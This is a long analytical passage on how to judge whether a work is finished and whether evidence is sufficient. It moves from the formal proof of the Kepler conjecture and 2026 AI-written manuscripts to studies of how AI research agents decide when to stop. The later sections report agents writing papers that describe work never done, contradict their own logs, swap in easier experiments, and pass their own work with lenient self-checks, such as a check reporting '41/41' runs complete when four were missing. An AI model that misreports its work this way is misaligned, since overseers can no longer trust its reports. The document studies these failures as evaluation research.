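Mathematical proof is the hardest case for the argument that examining evidence can't show whether it is enough. A proof is both something a mathematician makes and her evidence that a theorem is true. If every step follows, no later discovery could make the theorem false, however much depended on it. A reader should therefore be able to tell that the evidence is enough by examining the proof.

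Some proofs are too long for this. The Kepler conjecture of 1611 holds that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computer calculations. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that twelve referees worked on it for years until they were exhausted and quit. The full proof was published nearly eight years after he and Ferguson submitted it. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, quote the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias's account of the review. The referees checked many particular claims in detail and found them essentially correct every time. This strongly convinced them that the approach was right, but they never certified the whole proof.

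They were in much the same position as an inspector who has found only sound joints so far. Hales and colleagues later corrected hundreds of small errors elsewhere in the proof. The most significant was in the original argument for what they call the main estimate, the most technically demanding part of the text. All the errors could be repaired, and the theorem was true. But a reader in 2006 who wondered whether the proof was good enough had to consider how likely such errors were and how much work it would take to look for them. According to the argument, the same is true of evidence in general.

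Hales, frustrated by the delay, had already started a project to produce a formal proof. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes a formal proof as one in which every logical inference is checked back to the axioms of mathematics. Hales and his collaborators used programs called proof assistants. The main one, HOL Light, has a core of a few hundred lines of code that contains ten basic rules of inference and three mathematical axioms. Every deduction has to go through this core, so a mistake anywhere else should make the program reject the proof rather than accept a false theorem. The collaborators finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 years of combined work. They had written about half a million lines of proof code.

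They also found a bug in one of the original programs, which was meant to list every pattern that a counterexample could have. The bug did not affect the 1998 proof, which never ran the faulty code. But when Hales changed the definitions for a new version of the proof, the bug made the program miss two patterns in an early draft. A program that has passed every test so far can still fail when its task changes.

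Other researchers have used formal proof on software. Hales and colleagues mention two verified programs, the compiler CompCert and the operating system core seL4. Such a proof can cover every input, which testing can't do for most programs. But it shows only that the program meets its specification, which may leave out something users need.

### Whether it is the right theorem

The same gap exists in mathematics, because a proof assistant checks whether a formal statement follows from the axioms, and not whether it is the statement that anyone intended. The formal version of the Kepler conjecture concerns balls of radius 1. It states that for every packing there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* of at least 1, a sphere of radius *r* contains the centres of at most

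π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

balls. The first term corresponds to the density of the cannonball pyramid. The second allows for irregularities near the edge of the sphere, and matters less and less as *r* grows.

Suppose someone had put two phrases in the wrong order and written that for every packing *and every r* there is a number *c*. This version is trivially true. One can always pick a *c* large enough to cover the number of balls in a given sphere, so it implies nothing about how densely balls can fill space. A proof of it would be valid, and a proof assistant would accept it. Only a reader who knew what Kepler had claimed would notice that anything was wrong.

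Hales and colleagues therefore recommend that an auditor ask, "did the right theorem get formalized?" They kept the statement as simple as they could and proved some elementary facts about its symbols, for example that squaring their "square root" of a positive number gives back the number. One statement remained a worry because a different proof assistant had checked the list of patterns, and the collaborators had translated the result into HOL Light by hand. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link" in the project.

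### The manuscripts of October 2026

Formalizing the Kepler proof was a long project on a single theorem. On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with formal versions of many of the proofs written in Lean, another proof assistant. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of "thinking" by its ChatGPT Pro service. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a formal version.

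OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results that Lean hasn't checked.

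How much evidence an unchecked manuscript provides also depends on how many problems the model attempted, which the manuscript doesn't state. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If it had produced a convincing but wrong proof for only 1% of them, there would be 40 wrong results, and a quick reader would struggle to tell them from the correct ones. A researcher who searches many subgroups of patients for a significant effect creates the same problem. The number of attempts doesn't matter for a result that Lean has checked, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many other problems the model tried. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

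Some of the model's work has the opposite fault. It may be sufficient as evidence but is badly unfinished as writing. In September, OpenAI had announced that the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said it was "not written for humans" and needed serious rewriting. The bridge inspector who examines all 40 joints but leaves a page of scrawl likewise has enough evidence but an unfinished report.

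OpenAI also published a Lean version of its work on Navier–Stokes, and a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared it with the paper. The team's *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that one lemma in the paper states a stronger estimate than the corresponding Lean code. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. The team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the mismatch, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*.

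The mismatch probably isn't fatal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Hales likewise rewrote his proof of the Kepler conjecture so thoroughly for the computer that he and his colleagues don't claim to have verified the original. But they said so, and they gave each lemma a code that appears in both the rewritten text and the formal version, so that a reader can match the two. Without such a guide, someone who trusts the written argument because a machine has checked "the proof" is assuming that the two versions match, though perhaps nobody has compared them.

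### One task with two parts

A formal proof seems to be a case in which one judgment settles both whether a work is finished and whether an inquiry has enough evidence. Once the proof assistant accepts the last step, the proof is finished and, for the same reason, there is enough evidence for the formal statement. There shouldn't be such a case if artefacts and inquiries called for different kinds of judgment.

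The two judgments differ in more than degree. One can rank tasks by how much of what settles them is in front of the judge, with formal proofs near one end and the historian's boxes of letters near the other, but more of the same skill won't take someone from one end to the other. However good an inspector becomes at reading reports, she won't learn from a report on 12 joints whether the thirteenth is cracked.

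Deciding whether something is done is more accurately described as one task with two parts. One part is to compare what is in hand with a requirement, such as a form, a specification, a boundary or a plan for a painting. The other is to judge what the comparison leaves out, including whether the requirement is a good one, what the unexamined cases might show, and how bad a mistake would be. Programmers, planners and mathematicians have to do both. A poet who writes only for herself can rely almost entirely on comparison, since she sets the requirement and nobody suffers if it is a poor one. A historian reading letters can rely on it very little, because nobody has told her what would count as enough.

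On this view, the argument still supports a slightly different conclusion, that someone can be good at comparing work with a requirement without being good at judging what the requirement leaves out. The first ability takes careful attention to what is there, and the second takes knowledge of how things usually go wrong and who gets hurt when they do. The argument can't show whether people with one ability usually have the other. Comparing people who judge paintings with people who judge bridges wouldn't show it either, because the tasks differ in too many other ways. A fairer test would examine both abilities on the same piece of work, for example by giving someone the report on the 12 joints and asking first whether any part of it is missing, and then whether she would open the bridge.

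## Whether machines can tell that a work is finished

A language model that writes a report on a bridge inspection will also stop writing, usually at a sensible place. It is tempting to conclude that the model can tell when a report is finished. But a kitchen timer also stops at a sensible place if somebody sets it well. The claim that machines can judge whether a work is finished runs together four abilities:

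- ending an output, so that the text or picture stops somewhere
- scoring how good an output looks
- predicting whether people would call it finished
- deciding that one's own work is finished

A timer can stop a process but can't judge whether the work is finished. A critic who has never made anything might score pictures well and know which ones people would call finished, without having any work of her own to finish.

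### How a language model ends a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. One of these tokens is a special marker that means the text is over. In a translation example in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the programmer adds this marker to the end of every training sentence, so the model learns to predict it wherever such sentences tend to end. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that once the marker comes up, the response is "essentially complete", and the software fills any remaining places with padding.

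A language model needs some skill to end a letter in the right place, because it has to recognize that the letter has reached its signature. But it learns where its training texts end, which isn't always where they are finished. If a website cut off some of the training articles after three paragraphs, the model learns from those endings too.

Training with an end marker can also make a model track length. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captions, describes a 2020 experiment with a model that produced nested brackets. When trained without an end marker, the model could handle sequences up to ten times as long as any it had trained on. The experimenters thought the marker had led the model to keep a hidden count of its position in the sequence. Other researchers found translation models that stopped too early and captioning models that continued after covering everything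 relevant in the picture.

A model may even never stop. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) calls a sequence in which the marker never appears non-terminating. Suppose the chance of stopping is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. The chance that the model is still writing after *n* steps is:

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* + 1))

This approaches 1/2, so the model would write forever half the time, even though it could have stopped at any step. In practice the software sets a maximum length and cuts the text off there, regardless of what the text contains.

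### Schedules and scores

Many image generators use diffusion, which has no end marker. The generator starts with random noise. At each step, a neural network estimates how much of the image is noise, and the software removes some of it. Somebody usually sets the number of steps beforehand, perhaps 50, along with a schedule for how much noise should remain after each. The generator stops after the last step even if it has drawn a hand with six fingers. Some versions adjust the number of steps as they go, but only to keep numerical errors small, not because the picture needs more work.

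Programs that paint in strokes can stop based on the state of the picture rather than a fixed schedule, which looks more like judgment. Such a program might compare its canvas with a photograph, add whichever stroke brings the two closest together, and stop when no further stroke would help by more than a small amount. FRIDA, a painting robot from Carnegie Mellon University, photographs its canvas as it works and revises the remaining planned strokes.

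A program that evaluates only one stroke at a time can stop too early. Suppose it is painting a glass. A grey patch would make the picture 2 points worse, but a white highlight on top of the patch would then make it 5 points better. The highlight would do nothing on bare canvas. The program will never paint the patch, so it misses a net gain of 3 points. The bridge's owner makes the same mistake if he refuses a second load test without considering what he could do with a third.

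The score may also be the wrong one. *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022) describes how a photograph of the scene, placed next to its author's painting, revealed all the painting's technical flaws, but the author still liked the painting more. A program that scored resemblance to the photograph would have gone on correcting the flaws. The author begins a painting with some goal, may change that goal along the way, and stops when the painting seems "as good as I can make it". A programmer could replace resemblance with a better score, but would normally have to choose it before the program started painting.

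### How AARON finished a drawing

The painter Harold Cohen thought for decades about whether a machine can tell that a work is finished, while he developed AARON, a program that made drawings without help from a user. *What is an Image?* describes AARON at the end of 1978, when it had about 300 rules on several levels. The top level, ARTWORK, decided how to start a drawing and, eventually, when and how to finish it. Some of its early decisions might later determine the ending. Lower-level rules took account of how many figures AARON had drawn, how many of them were open shapes, and how much space was left. A rule for ending the drawing could use the same facts.

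Whatever AARON's stopping rule was, it didn't involve judging the drawing. Cohen wrote that the program lacked the critical judgment to call one of its drawings better than another, and couldn't tell whether it was doing well or badly. He thought this was partly because art-making has no clear goals like those that let a chess player work out whether a move was good.

A program that cannot judge pictures at all can still end them at a point people accept, as AARON did. Cohen showed the program at exhibitions in Kassel and Amsterdam that had almost half a million visitors between them. He kept no formal records, but reports that most people saw landscapes and creatures in the drawings and only a few saw random squiggles.

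Later versions of AARON drew recognisable things. Cohen explains in *How to Draw Three People in a Botanical Garden* that AARON began by choosing a class of picture, which listed what the picture could contain and in what order, from front to back. An entry might call for "some" trees, meaning any number from zero to four. AARON worked through the entries and found room for each. The drawing presumably ended when AARON reached the end of the list or ran out of room.

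Cohen also wanted a program that could find faults in its own work. In a 1982 lecture, *How to Make a Drawing*, he described his plans for a successor to AARON. After drawing a closed shape, the program might find that the shape was too simple because its outline was short for its area (a circle has the shortest possible outline for its area). The program would then search its memory for something to add. This is much closer to how a painter decides that a picture needs more work. But Cohen had not yet given the program any such criteria, and its memory held only about twenty items.

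AARON was painting in colour by 1995, but it couldn't see. In *The Robotic Artist*, an interview with Becky Cohen, Harold Cohen explained that he had to write rules about colour to replace the feedback that people get from looking. AARON worked out the whole painting on one computer and stored it as a file of instructions, which a second computer used to control a robot arm. The painting's end point was therefore fixed before any dye touched the paper. Cohen said that a vivid green in the pot might turn into a dull green with yellow outlines on the paper. A human painter who saw this might decide to keep working.

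### What scorers learn from people

Programmers can now give a machine something like an opinion of a picture by training it on people's opinions. For an aesthetic scorer, people rate thousands of images, say from 1 to 10, and a neural network learns to predict the average rating. For a preference model, people choose between two images or two texts. The model gives each a score *s*, and a common formula turns the scores into a prediction:

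probability that people choose A over B = 1/(1 + *e*^(*s*_B − *s*_A))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices as well as possible.

Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, because the predictions depend only on the differences between scores. So no number on this scale means "finished". A painting program could keep working until its picture scored 5, but somebody would have to decide that 5 was enough.

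Preference models predict choices between images fairly well. In 2023 Yuval Kirstain and colleagues reported that their model, PickScore, picked the image that a user had preferred 70.5% of the time, compared with 68% for human experts. In 2025 Yuhang Ma and colleagues trained a model on more than a million comparisons that was right 67% to 85% of the time on four sets of test images. These figures depend on how much people agree. If they split 70 to 30 over every pair, even a perfect model could match only 70% of their choices. Reuben Luera and colleagues (2025) compared three language models with human judges of user interfaces and found that the models came close to people on some qualities but not others.

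The results for creative writing are more mixed. *LitBench* (2025) used 2,480 pairs of stories in which Reddit readers had preferred one to the other. The best general-purpose model agreed with the readers 73% of the time, and models trained for the task reached 78%. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used 1,800 pairs matched for accuracy and length, which removes some of the easiest clues. Language models without special training were right 53.9% of the time on average, barely better than chance. Preference models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing were right 81.8% of the time. Newer models may do better on both tests.

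An overall percentage can hide how models and people differ. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 language models and seven people compared two answers to the question of what you would paint on your first day as an artist. Answer A suggests a sunrise, a landscape or a house in the wilderness. Answer B describes an unbroken stream of colour, full of joy. All seven people found B more creative, as did 19 of the models, and the other two models gave no clear answer. All five people who had an overall preference chose B, but the models split 13 to 8, so two of them picked at random would agree only about half the time. These models could apparently recognise creativity as people do without agreeing on how much it should count. This is one case with very few people, and their preference is open to dispute because the dataset that the answers came from labels A as the better one.

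### Good and finished

Even a perfect preference model might not identify which works are finished, because people can prefer a lively sketch to a dull portrait while knowing that only the portrait is finished. A scorer that rewards detail or length would have a worse problem. By length alone, for example, no text would ever be finished, because one could always add a sentence. In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding a language model only for length reproduced most of the improvement it got from a preference model.

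Other tests come closer to the subject, but they don't measure whether a machine can tell that a work is finished. In *PainterBench* (2026), language models turn an incomplete shape into a full drawing, and people rate how creative the drawing is and whether it shows something recognisable. The instructions don't cover whether the drawing needs more work. For *PPJudge* (2025), experts scored the whole process of making a painting, including whether the result matched the prompt or reference image, whether the style stayed consistent, and whether the colours and composition became richer. They also marked a process down for excessive corrections. But a high score on all of these doesn't show that the painter stopped at the right time.

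This half of the hypothesis is therefore largely untested. One could test it by showing a model ten stages of a painting in random order and asking at which stage the painter stopped. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, but a model that always chose the most detailed picture might do very well without being able to tell when a work is finished. To detect this, the test would need to include work by painters who went too far and covered up something better, as Frenhofer did, and deliberate fragments, such as the sham ruin. For the fragments, the test would have to specify whether the model should judge if the work looks whole to viewers or if its maker had decided it was finished, since a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

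### Whether a model could leave its work alone

On Trogdon and Livingston's account, a model could decide that its *own* work is finished only if it had a completion disposition, a tendency to leave the work alone that comes from its own reasoning.

AARON had no such disposition. Cohen said in his lecture that a drawing vanished from the program's memory as soon as it was complete. AARON left old drawings alone only because it had no means of changing them, like the painter whose heart attack keeps her from her canvas. A diffusion generator that has run its last step likewise leaves its image alone only because it has no means of changing it.

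A language model can revise its work, but it may be too willing to. Philippe Laban and colleagues (2023) challenged models' answers to questions, for example by asking "Are you sure?" On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time and became less accurate. Those models are old, and the questions had right answers, whereas how a story should end does not. Still, a model that rewrites its story whenever anyone wonders about the ending is not disposed to leave the story alone, however good it is.

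Users may be more like clients than like a friend who shares the studio. A ghostwriter may think her draft is done and still change it because her client asks her to. A fairer test would tell the model that the decision is its own, show it several possible changes, and see whether it makes any. Since models usually pick tokens partly at random, the experimenter would have to repeat this many times. If the model left the story alone in 55 of 100 runs and rewrote it in the rest, it would hardly have a settled tendency.

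Suppose the model left its story alone nearly every time, but changed it when there was an obvious flaw. It would then be responding to the story and not just refusing to work. Whether this comes from reasoning depends on what beliefs and desires are. Some philosophers think any state counts as a belief if it plays the right part in producing behaviour, and they could accept that the model has finished its story. Others think a belief requires more, perhaps consciousness or some contact with the world. They might compare the model to Kant's bees, which make honeycomb well but not by reasoned choice. A better test of aesthetic judgment wouldn't settle this disagreement.

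### Picking one picture out of many

Usually a person decides when to stop. Suppose a woman types a description into an image generator, looks through 200 pictures, and keeps one. If that picture is finished, her decision seems to have finished it. But Trogdon and Livingston hold that only a work's author can finish it, so her decision finished the picture only if choosing it made her its author.

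Photography suggests that choosing a picture can be part of being its author. A photographer may take 200 pictures and print one, and the print is still regarded as her work. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court reasoned similarly about a man who had made a picture with the generator Stable Diffusion. It held that he was the author because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings until the picture was what he wanted.

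The opposing view is that someone who chooses between a machine's outputs is more like a patron who orders a portrait and chooses between the painter's sketches. A photographer, by contrast, also decides where to stand and when to press the shutter. The United States Copyright Office took this side in a January 2025 report. It concluded that prompts alone don't currently give people enough control over the result to make them its authors, and that choosing between outputs they don't control doesn't make them authors either.

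Control comes in degrees, though. Choosing one picture out of 200 takes at most eight yes-or-no decisions, since eight are enough to distinguish 256 pictures. But suppose she chooses one of four pictures, asks for four variations on it, and does this 30 times. She has taken one of 4³⁰ possible routes, or about a billion billion. This looks much more like making a picture, if she was working towards something and not just clicking on whatever she liked. The number of routes doesn't show whether she was, because someone clicking at random 30 times would take an equally rare route.

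Cohen's practice is an intermediate case. Before AARON could use colour, he coloured some of its drawings by hand and signed them. AARON could end a drawing, but only Cohen could decide that the coloured picture was done. He felt no discomfort about colouring and signing them, because AARON would never have existed in the world of art without his efforts and instructions. He had a stronger claim to the work than someone who only picks from a machine's output, since he had written the rules and added to the result.

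It may also matter why anyone wants to name an author. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, point out that many works have had no author, such as epic poems passed down by recitation. They regard the search for an author of machine-made work as an attempt to control which interpretation is definitive. This seems right about some disputes over meaning, but a publisher who wants to know whether a picture is final still needs somebody to ask.

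The woman with 200 pictures is probably the best person to ask, even if she isn't an author in the full sense. Gover distinguishes completing a work from ratifying it as one's own. The woman ratifies the picture by posting it under her name, which she could also do with a picture she had no part in making. She has a better claim to have finished it if she could have gone on changing it, considered doing so, and left it alone because of how it looked. In that case, on the disposition account, the 199 pictures she rejected were never finished, although the generator ran the same number of steps for all 200.

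## Whether machines can tell that evidence is enough

The woman who picked one picture out of 200 could decide by looking at the pictures, but an AI agent investigating a question has to decide whether it has looked far enough beyond its own work. Researchers have tested this ability fairly directly, and one test also covers whether the agent's work is complete.

### Complete, sufficient and honest

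For *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), Lee and colleagues had ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and say what each would have to achieve. One proposal was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Nine agents each worked on all 15 problems, with no time limit, and submitted a total of 135 papers along with their code and logs.

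Each problem had its own rubric, a list of specific questions about the work. An AI agent drafted the rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. One group of questions covered completeness, including records such as a plan written before the experiments ran. Another covered sufficiency, or whether the results met the scientist's conditions. A third covered integrity, for example whether a reader could trace every number in the paper to a log.

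Under strict grading, a paper passed a group only if it passed every question in it, and no paper passed all three groups. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed on integrity, most often because the paper didn't match its code, its numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, or it described work the agent had never done. Only one paper was complete, and none was sufficient.

The agents therefore failed at completeness almost as thoroughly as at sufficiency, which fits poorly with the hypothesis that machines judge completeness better. One complete paper against none is also weak evidence of a difference, because strict grading makes longer lists harder to pass. An agent that passes each question 80% of the time, independently, will pass all of 10 questions about 11% of the time and all of 20 about 1% of the time.

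Lee and colleagues also report a more lenient grading, in which a paper needs to pass only 90% of the questions in a group. The table converts their percentages into numbers of papers, out of 15 for each agent:

| Agent | Honest | Complete | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
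| Four other agents together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In total, 15 papers were nearly complete and 12 were nearly sufficient. GPT-6 Astra fits the hypothesis, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did slightly better on sufficiency. There are too few papers for either pattern to mean much.

Of the 135 submissions, 128 had inadequate files or records. Someone who read only the paper might not notice this, and Lee and colleagues say that agents readily produce papers that look like follow-ups. So the agents may be good at making a paper seem complete but poor at checking it against a list of requirements, even though they had seen all the requirements in advance.

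The scores also measure what the agents produced, which isn't direct evidence of their judgment, since an agent might hand in a paper that it has correctly judged to be inadequate. The scientists had already decided how much evidence would be enough, so the agents only had to compare their work with that standard. A bridge inspector whose employer hasn't set a requirement has a harder job, because the inspector must also decide how much evidence is enough.

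The newest models did much better than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 passed about 60% of the integrity questions and 67% of the others, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% and 80%. Under strict grading, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6 honest papers and GPT-6 Astra wrote 11. These results call for some caution because GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own. It graded each paper four times, and a paper passed a question only if at least three of the four grades were passes. This protects against random errors but not against a consistent bias toward its own way of working. However, that bias wouldn't explain the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5.

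### Forty-one runs out of forty-one

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it recognised that it was missing a requirement but documented the problem instead of fixing it, and in 21 it replaced the required work with something easier.

In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, 6 and 7, but its launch program included these families only at setting 7. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had run, which compared the completed runs against the launch program's list instead of the original plan. This check reported "41/41" runs complete, although four planned experiments had never run. Claude Fable 5 continued to rely on this result in later reviews.

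An inspector would make the same mistake if she listed the 12 joints she had examined and then confirmed that she had examined every joint on the list. The check isn't a severe test in Mayo's terms, because it would have passed however many experiments the launcher had left out. The agent also didn't need any new information to discover the mistake, since the four missing experiments were in its own plan and it could have found them by comparing two lists.

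GPT-5.6 Sol made a different mistake by writing a paper after correctly judging that its results weren't good enough. It noticed that its new method did worse than the existing one when fitted to all the data, and later acknowledged that the method had missed its target and performed worse on three other materials. It then wrote the paper and checked that its experimental records were complete, which didn't address the poor results.

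Reporting a failed method is better than hiding it, and human scientists also run out of ideas, but the agent had no deadline. Even so, more time may not have helped, since the papers an agent spent longer on were on average no better than its other papers. This comparison is rough, because an agent may spend longest on the hardest problems.

### Answering too early

The most familiar failure is stopping while the evidence is still poor, which doctors do too. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents do this when answering factual questions with a search tool. They examined 28,493 records of such searches and counted the evidence after each search as good if it was both clear and sufficient to answer the question.

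All the agents were based on small models with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In 63.1% of cases, the basic model answered without ever having found good evidence. Showing it a few examples first reduced this to 51.1%. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces those that earn a reward, answered without good evidence in 35.3% of cases.

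An agent that never answered would score a perfect 0% on this measure, so Shao and colleagues also counted the opposite error, in which an agent finds good evidence but fails to answer. This error rose from 3.0% in the basic model to 8.5% in the trained agents, but the two errors combined still fell from about 66% to 44%.

The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence, but only 8.4% of the time when they answered early, with poor evidence. Even the higher rate is low, which suggests that these small models often struggled to use good evidence.

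There are two reasons to treat the percentages as approximate. First, another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rated the quality of the evidence, and its ratings usually, but not always, matched those of human experts. Second, it rated the results of each search separately, so an agent that found one of two necessary facts in its first search and the other in its second might have had enough evidence without any single search being rated "good". But the differences between the agents are probably too big for this to explain, since they all answered the same kinds of question.

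### Collecting evidence and not using it

An agent can also collect plenty of evidence and then ignore it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks in eight fields. One task was to identify the ions in a solution from a limited sample, and another was to infer the layout of a hidden circuit.

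They labelled each step of an agent's work as, for example, forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction or changing a belief, and recorded which steps drew on which. In 68% of the runs, the agent gathered evidence that it then didn't use. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis but never designed an experiment to test it. It changed a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%, and used several independent tests on the same hypothesis in only 7%.

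The 68% may be less serious than it sounds, because a run seems to count as ignoring evidence if the agent ignored even one result. An agent that ignored a random 5% of results would ignore at least one in about 68% of runs with 22 results (1 − 0.95²²). Some of the ignored results may also have been unimportant. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of runs, on tasks that mainly required following a known procedure, where ignoring a routine result might do little harm. The figure was 60% on tasks that required testing hypotheses. Human scientists' scores on the same measures would be a useful comparison.

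The lack of independent tests is harder to excuse. If an agent thinks a solution contains silver and one test result fits, it still has to consider what else could have produced that result. Otherwise it can't tell whether the test settles the question or is only consistent with its guess.

Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents part of the record of an earlier, successful run. On procedural tasks, one or two correct steps were enough to improve performance. On the harder tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The software around the model made little difference to performance compared with the model itself, so Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software alone won't fix the problem.

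These results may not apply to current agents, because newer models have replaced GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, the three models studied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the labelling.

### Calling a source useless and searching again

When an agent stops at the wrong time, it may have misjudged its evidence, or it may have judged the evidence correctly and not acted on that judgment. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separates these failures by deliberately breaking a search tool. Each agent had eight actions in which to search and answer a question that required two facts. In some runs, the tool returned an irrelevant paragraph every time. In others, it recovered after one to three failures, so an agent that always gave up immediately would also do badly.

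After each result, the experimenters copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The question never appeared in the original conversation, so it couldn't affect what the agent did next.

The seven agents were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to search. They labeled the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7% of the questions. On the rest, they kept searching until they ran out of actions.

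In these cases, the agent could often have answered from memory. When the harness (the software that runs a model's tools and can force it to continue or stop) made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. Without being forced, it had answered only one of them.

An agent may stop because time is short, not because of the evidence it has seen. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared runs that had reached the same step. Suppose two agents have each seen five results. The first agent's results were all useless. The second agent's latest result was also useless, but an earlier one was useful. If agents stop because useless results have piled up, the first should be more likely to stop, but if they stop because time is short, both should be equally likely to.

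Without help, the four openly available general models were 2 to 11 percentage points *less* likely to stop after an unbroken run of useless results. This is partly reasonable, since an agent that has found something useful may be ready to answer. But when Zhang and colleagues allowed for that, each further useless result made no difference, or slightly reduced the small models' chance of answering.

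They then tried several ways of helping:

- They told the agents that they could answer from memory. Qwen3-8B began to stop earlier, but it often did so even when the tool was about to recover.
- They told the agents how many actions they had. The small models mostly waited for the last action. When the limit doubled from 8 to 16, they waited for the sixteenth, searched about twice as much, and did no better.
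- They stated a rule in words, to answer after five useless results in a row. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it, and only partly.
- They showed the small models a running count of useless results at every step. The models still didn't stop because of the count.

The rule worked when the harness enforced it by leaving the agent no option except to answer. Averaged over the different patterns of failure, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50% to 60%, and all four open models improved too. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting, but it still used all its actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it.

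The paragraphs were easy to recognise as useless because most had nothing to do with the question. A simple program that counted the words shared by the question and the result judged them about as well as the agents did. When the paragraphs were on topic but unhelpful, the agents recognised them as useless only 76–97% of the time. The rule of five also suited a tool that recovered after three failures or not at all, whereas with a real search engine nobody knows in advance how long to wait.

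The experiment also tests only one reason to stop, which is that a broken tool keeps the agent from getting more evidence. This differs from stopping because it has enough. Nance connects the two, since he thinks there is enough evidence when getting more is no longer worthwhile. But an agent could learn to abandon broken tools and still accept the first plausible answer from a working one.

The same agent can stop too early on some questions and too late on others. When the tool was broken throughout, Search-R1 answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of the questions, but searched until it ran out of actions on 45%. Telling it either to search more or to search less would have made one of these problems worse. Its decision to stop depends too little on what it has found.

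### Two papers that their judges rejected

Research is harder to grade than factual questions, which usually have short answers that the experimenter knows, because nobody may know the answer to a research question yet. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, got around this by using the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers. They gave each question to an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's two papers, scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and rejected both.

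One question was how to detect when new data differ too much for a model of tabular data to handle. The agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after small tests. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this "a huge leap". The agent had generalized from a few approaches to all possible ones, which can't be checked one by one because there is no complete list of them.

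The other agent planned to explore for about 42 hours but chose a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Each agent could send its drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds of review, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Like the agents with the broken search tool, it had an accurate verdict and did little about it. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewer may have rejected everything, since it never saw a good paper.

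Both papers were also unfinished because they ran onto a tenth page when the conference allowed nine, which alone would have disqualified them. An agent can count pages without judging evidence, so this failure is a second reason to doubt that completeness is the easy part for machines.

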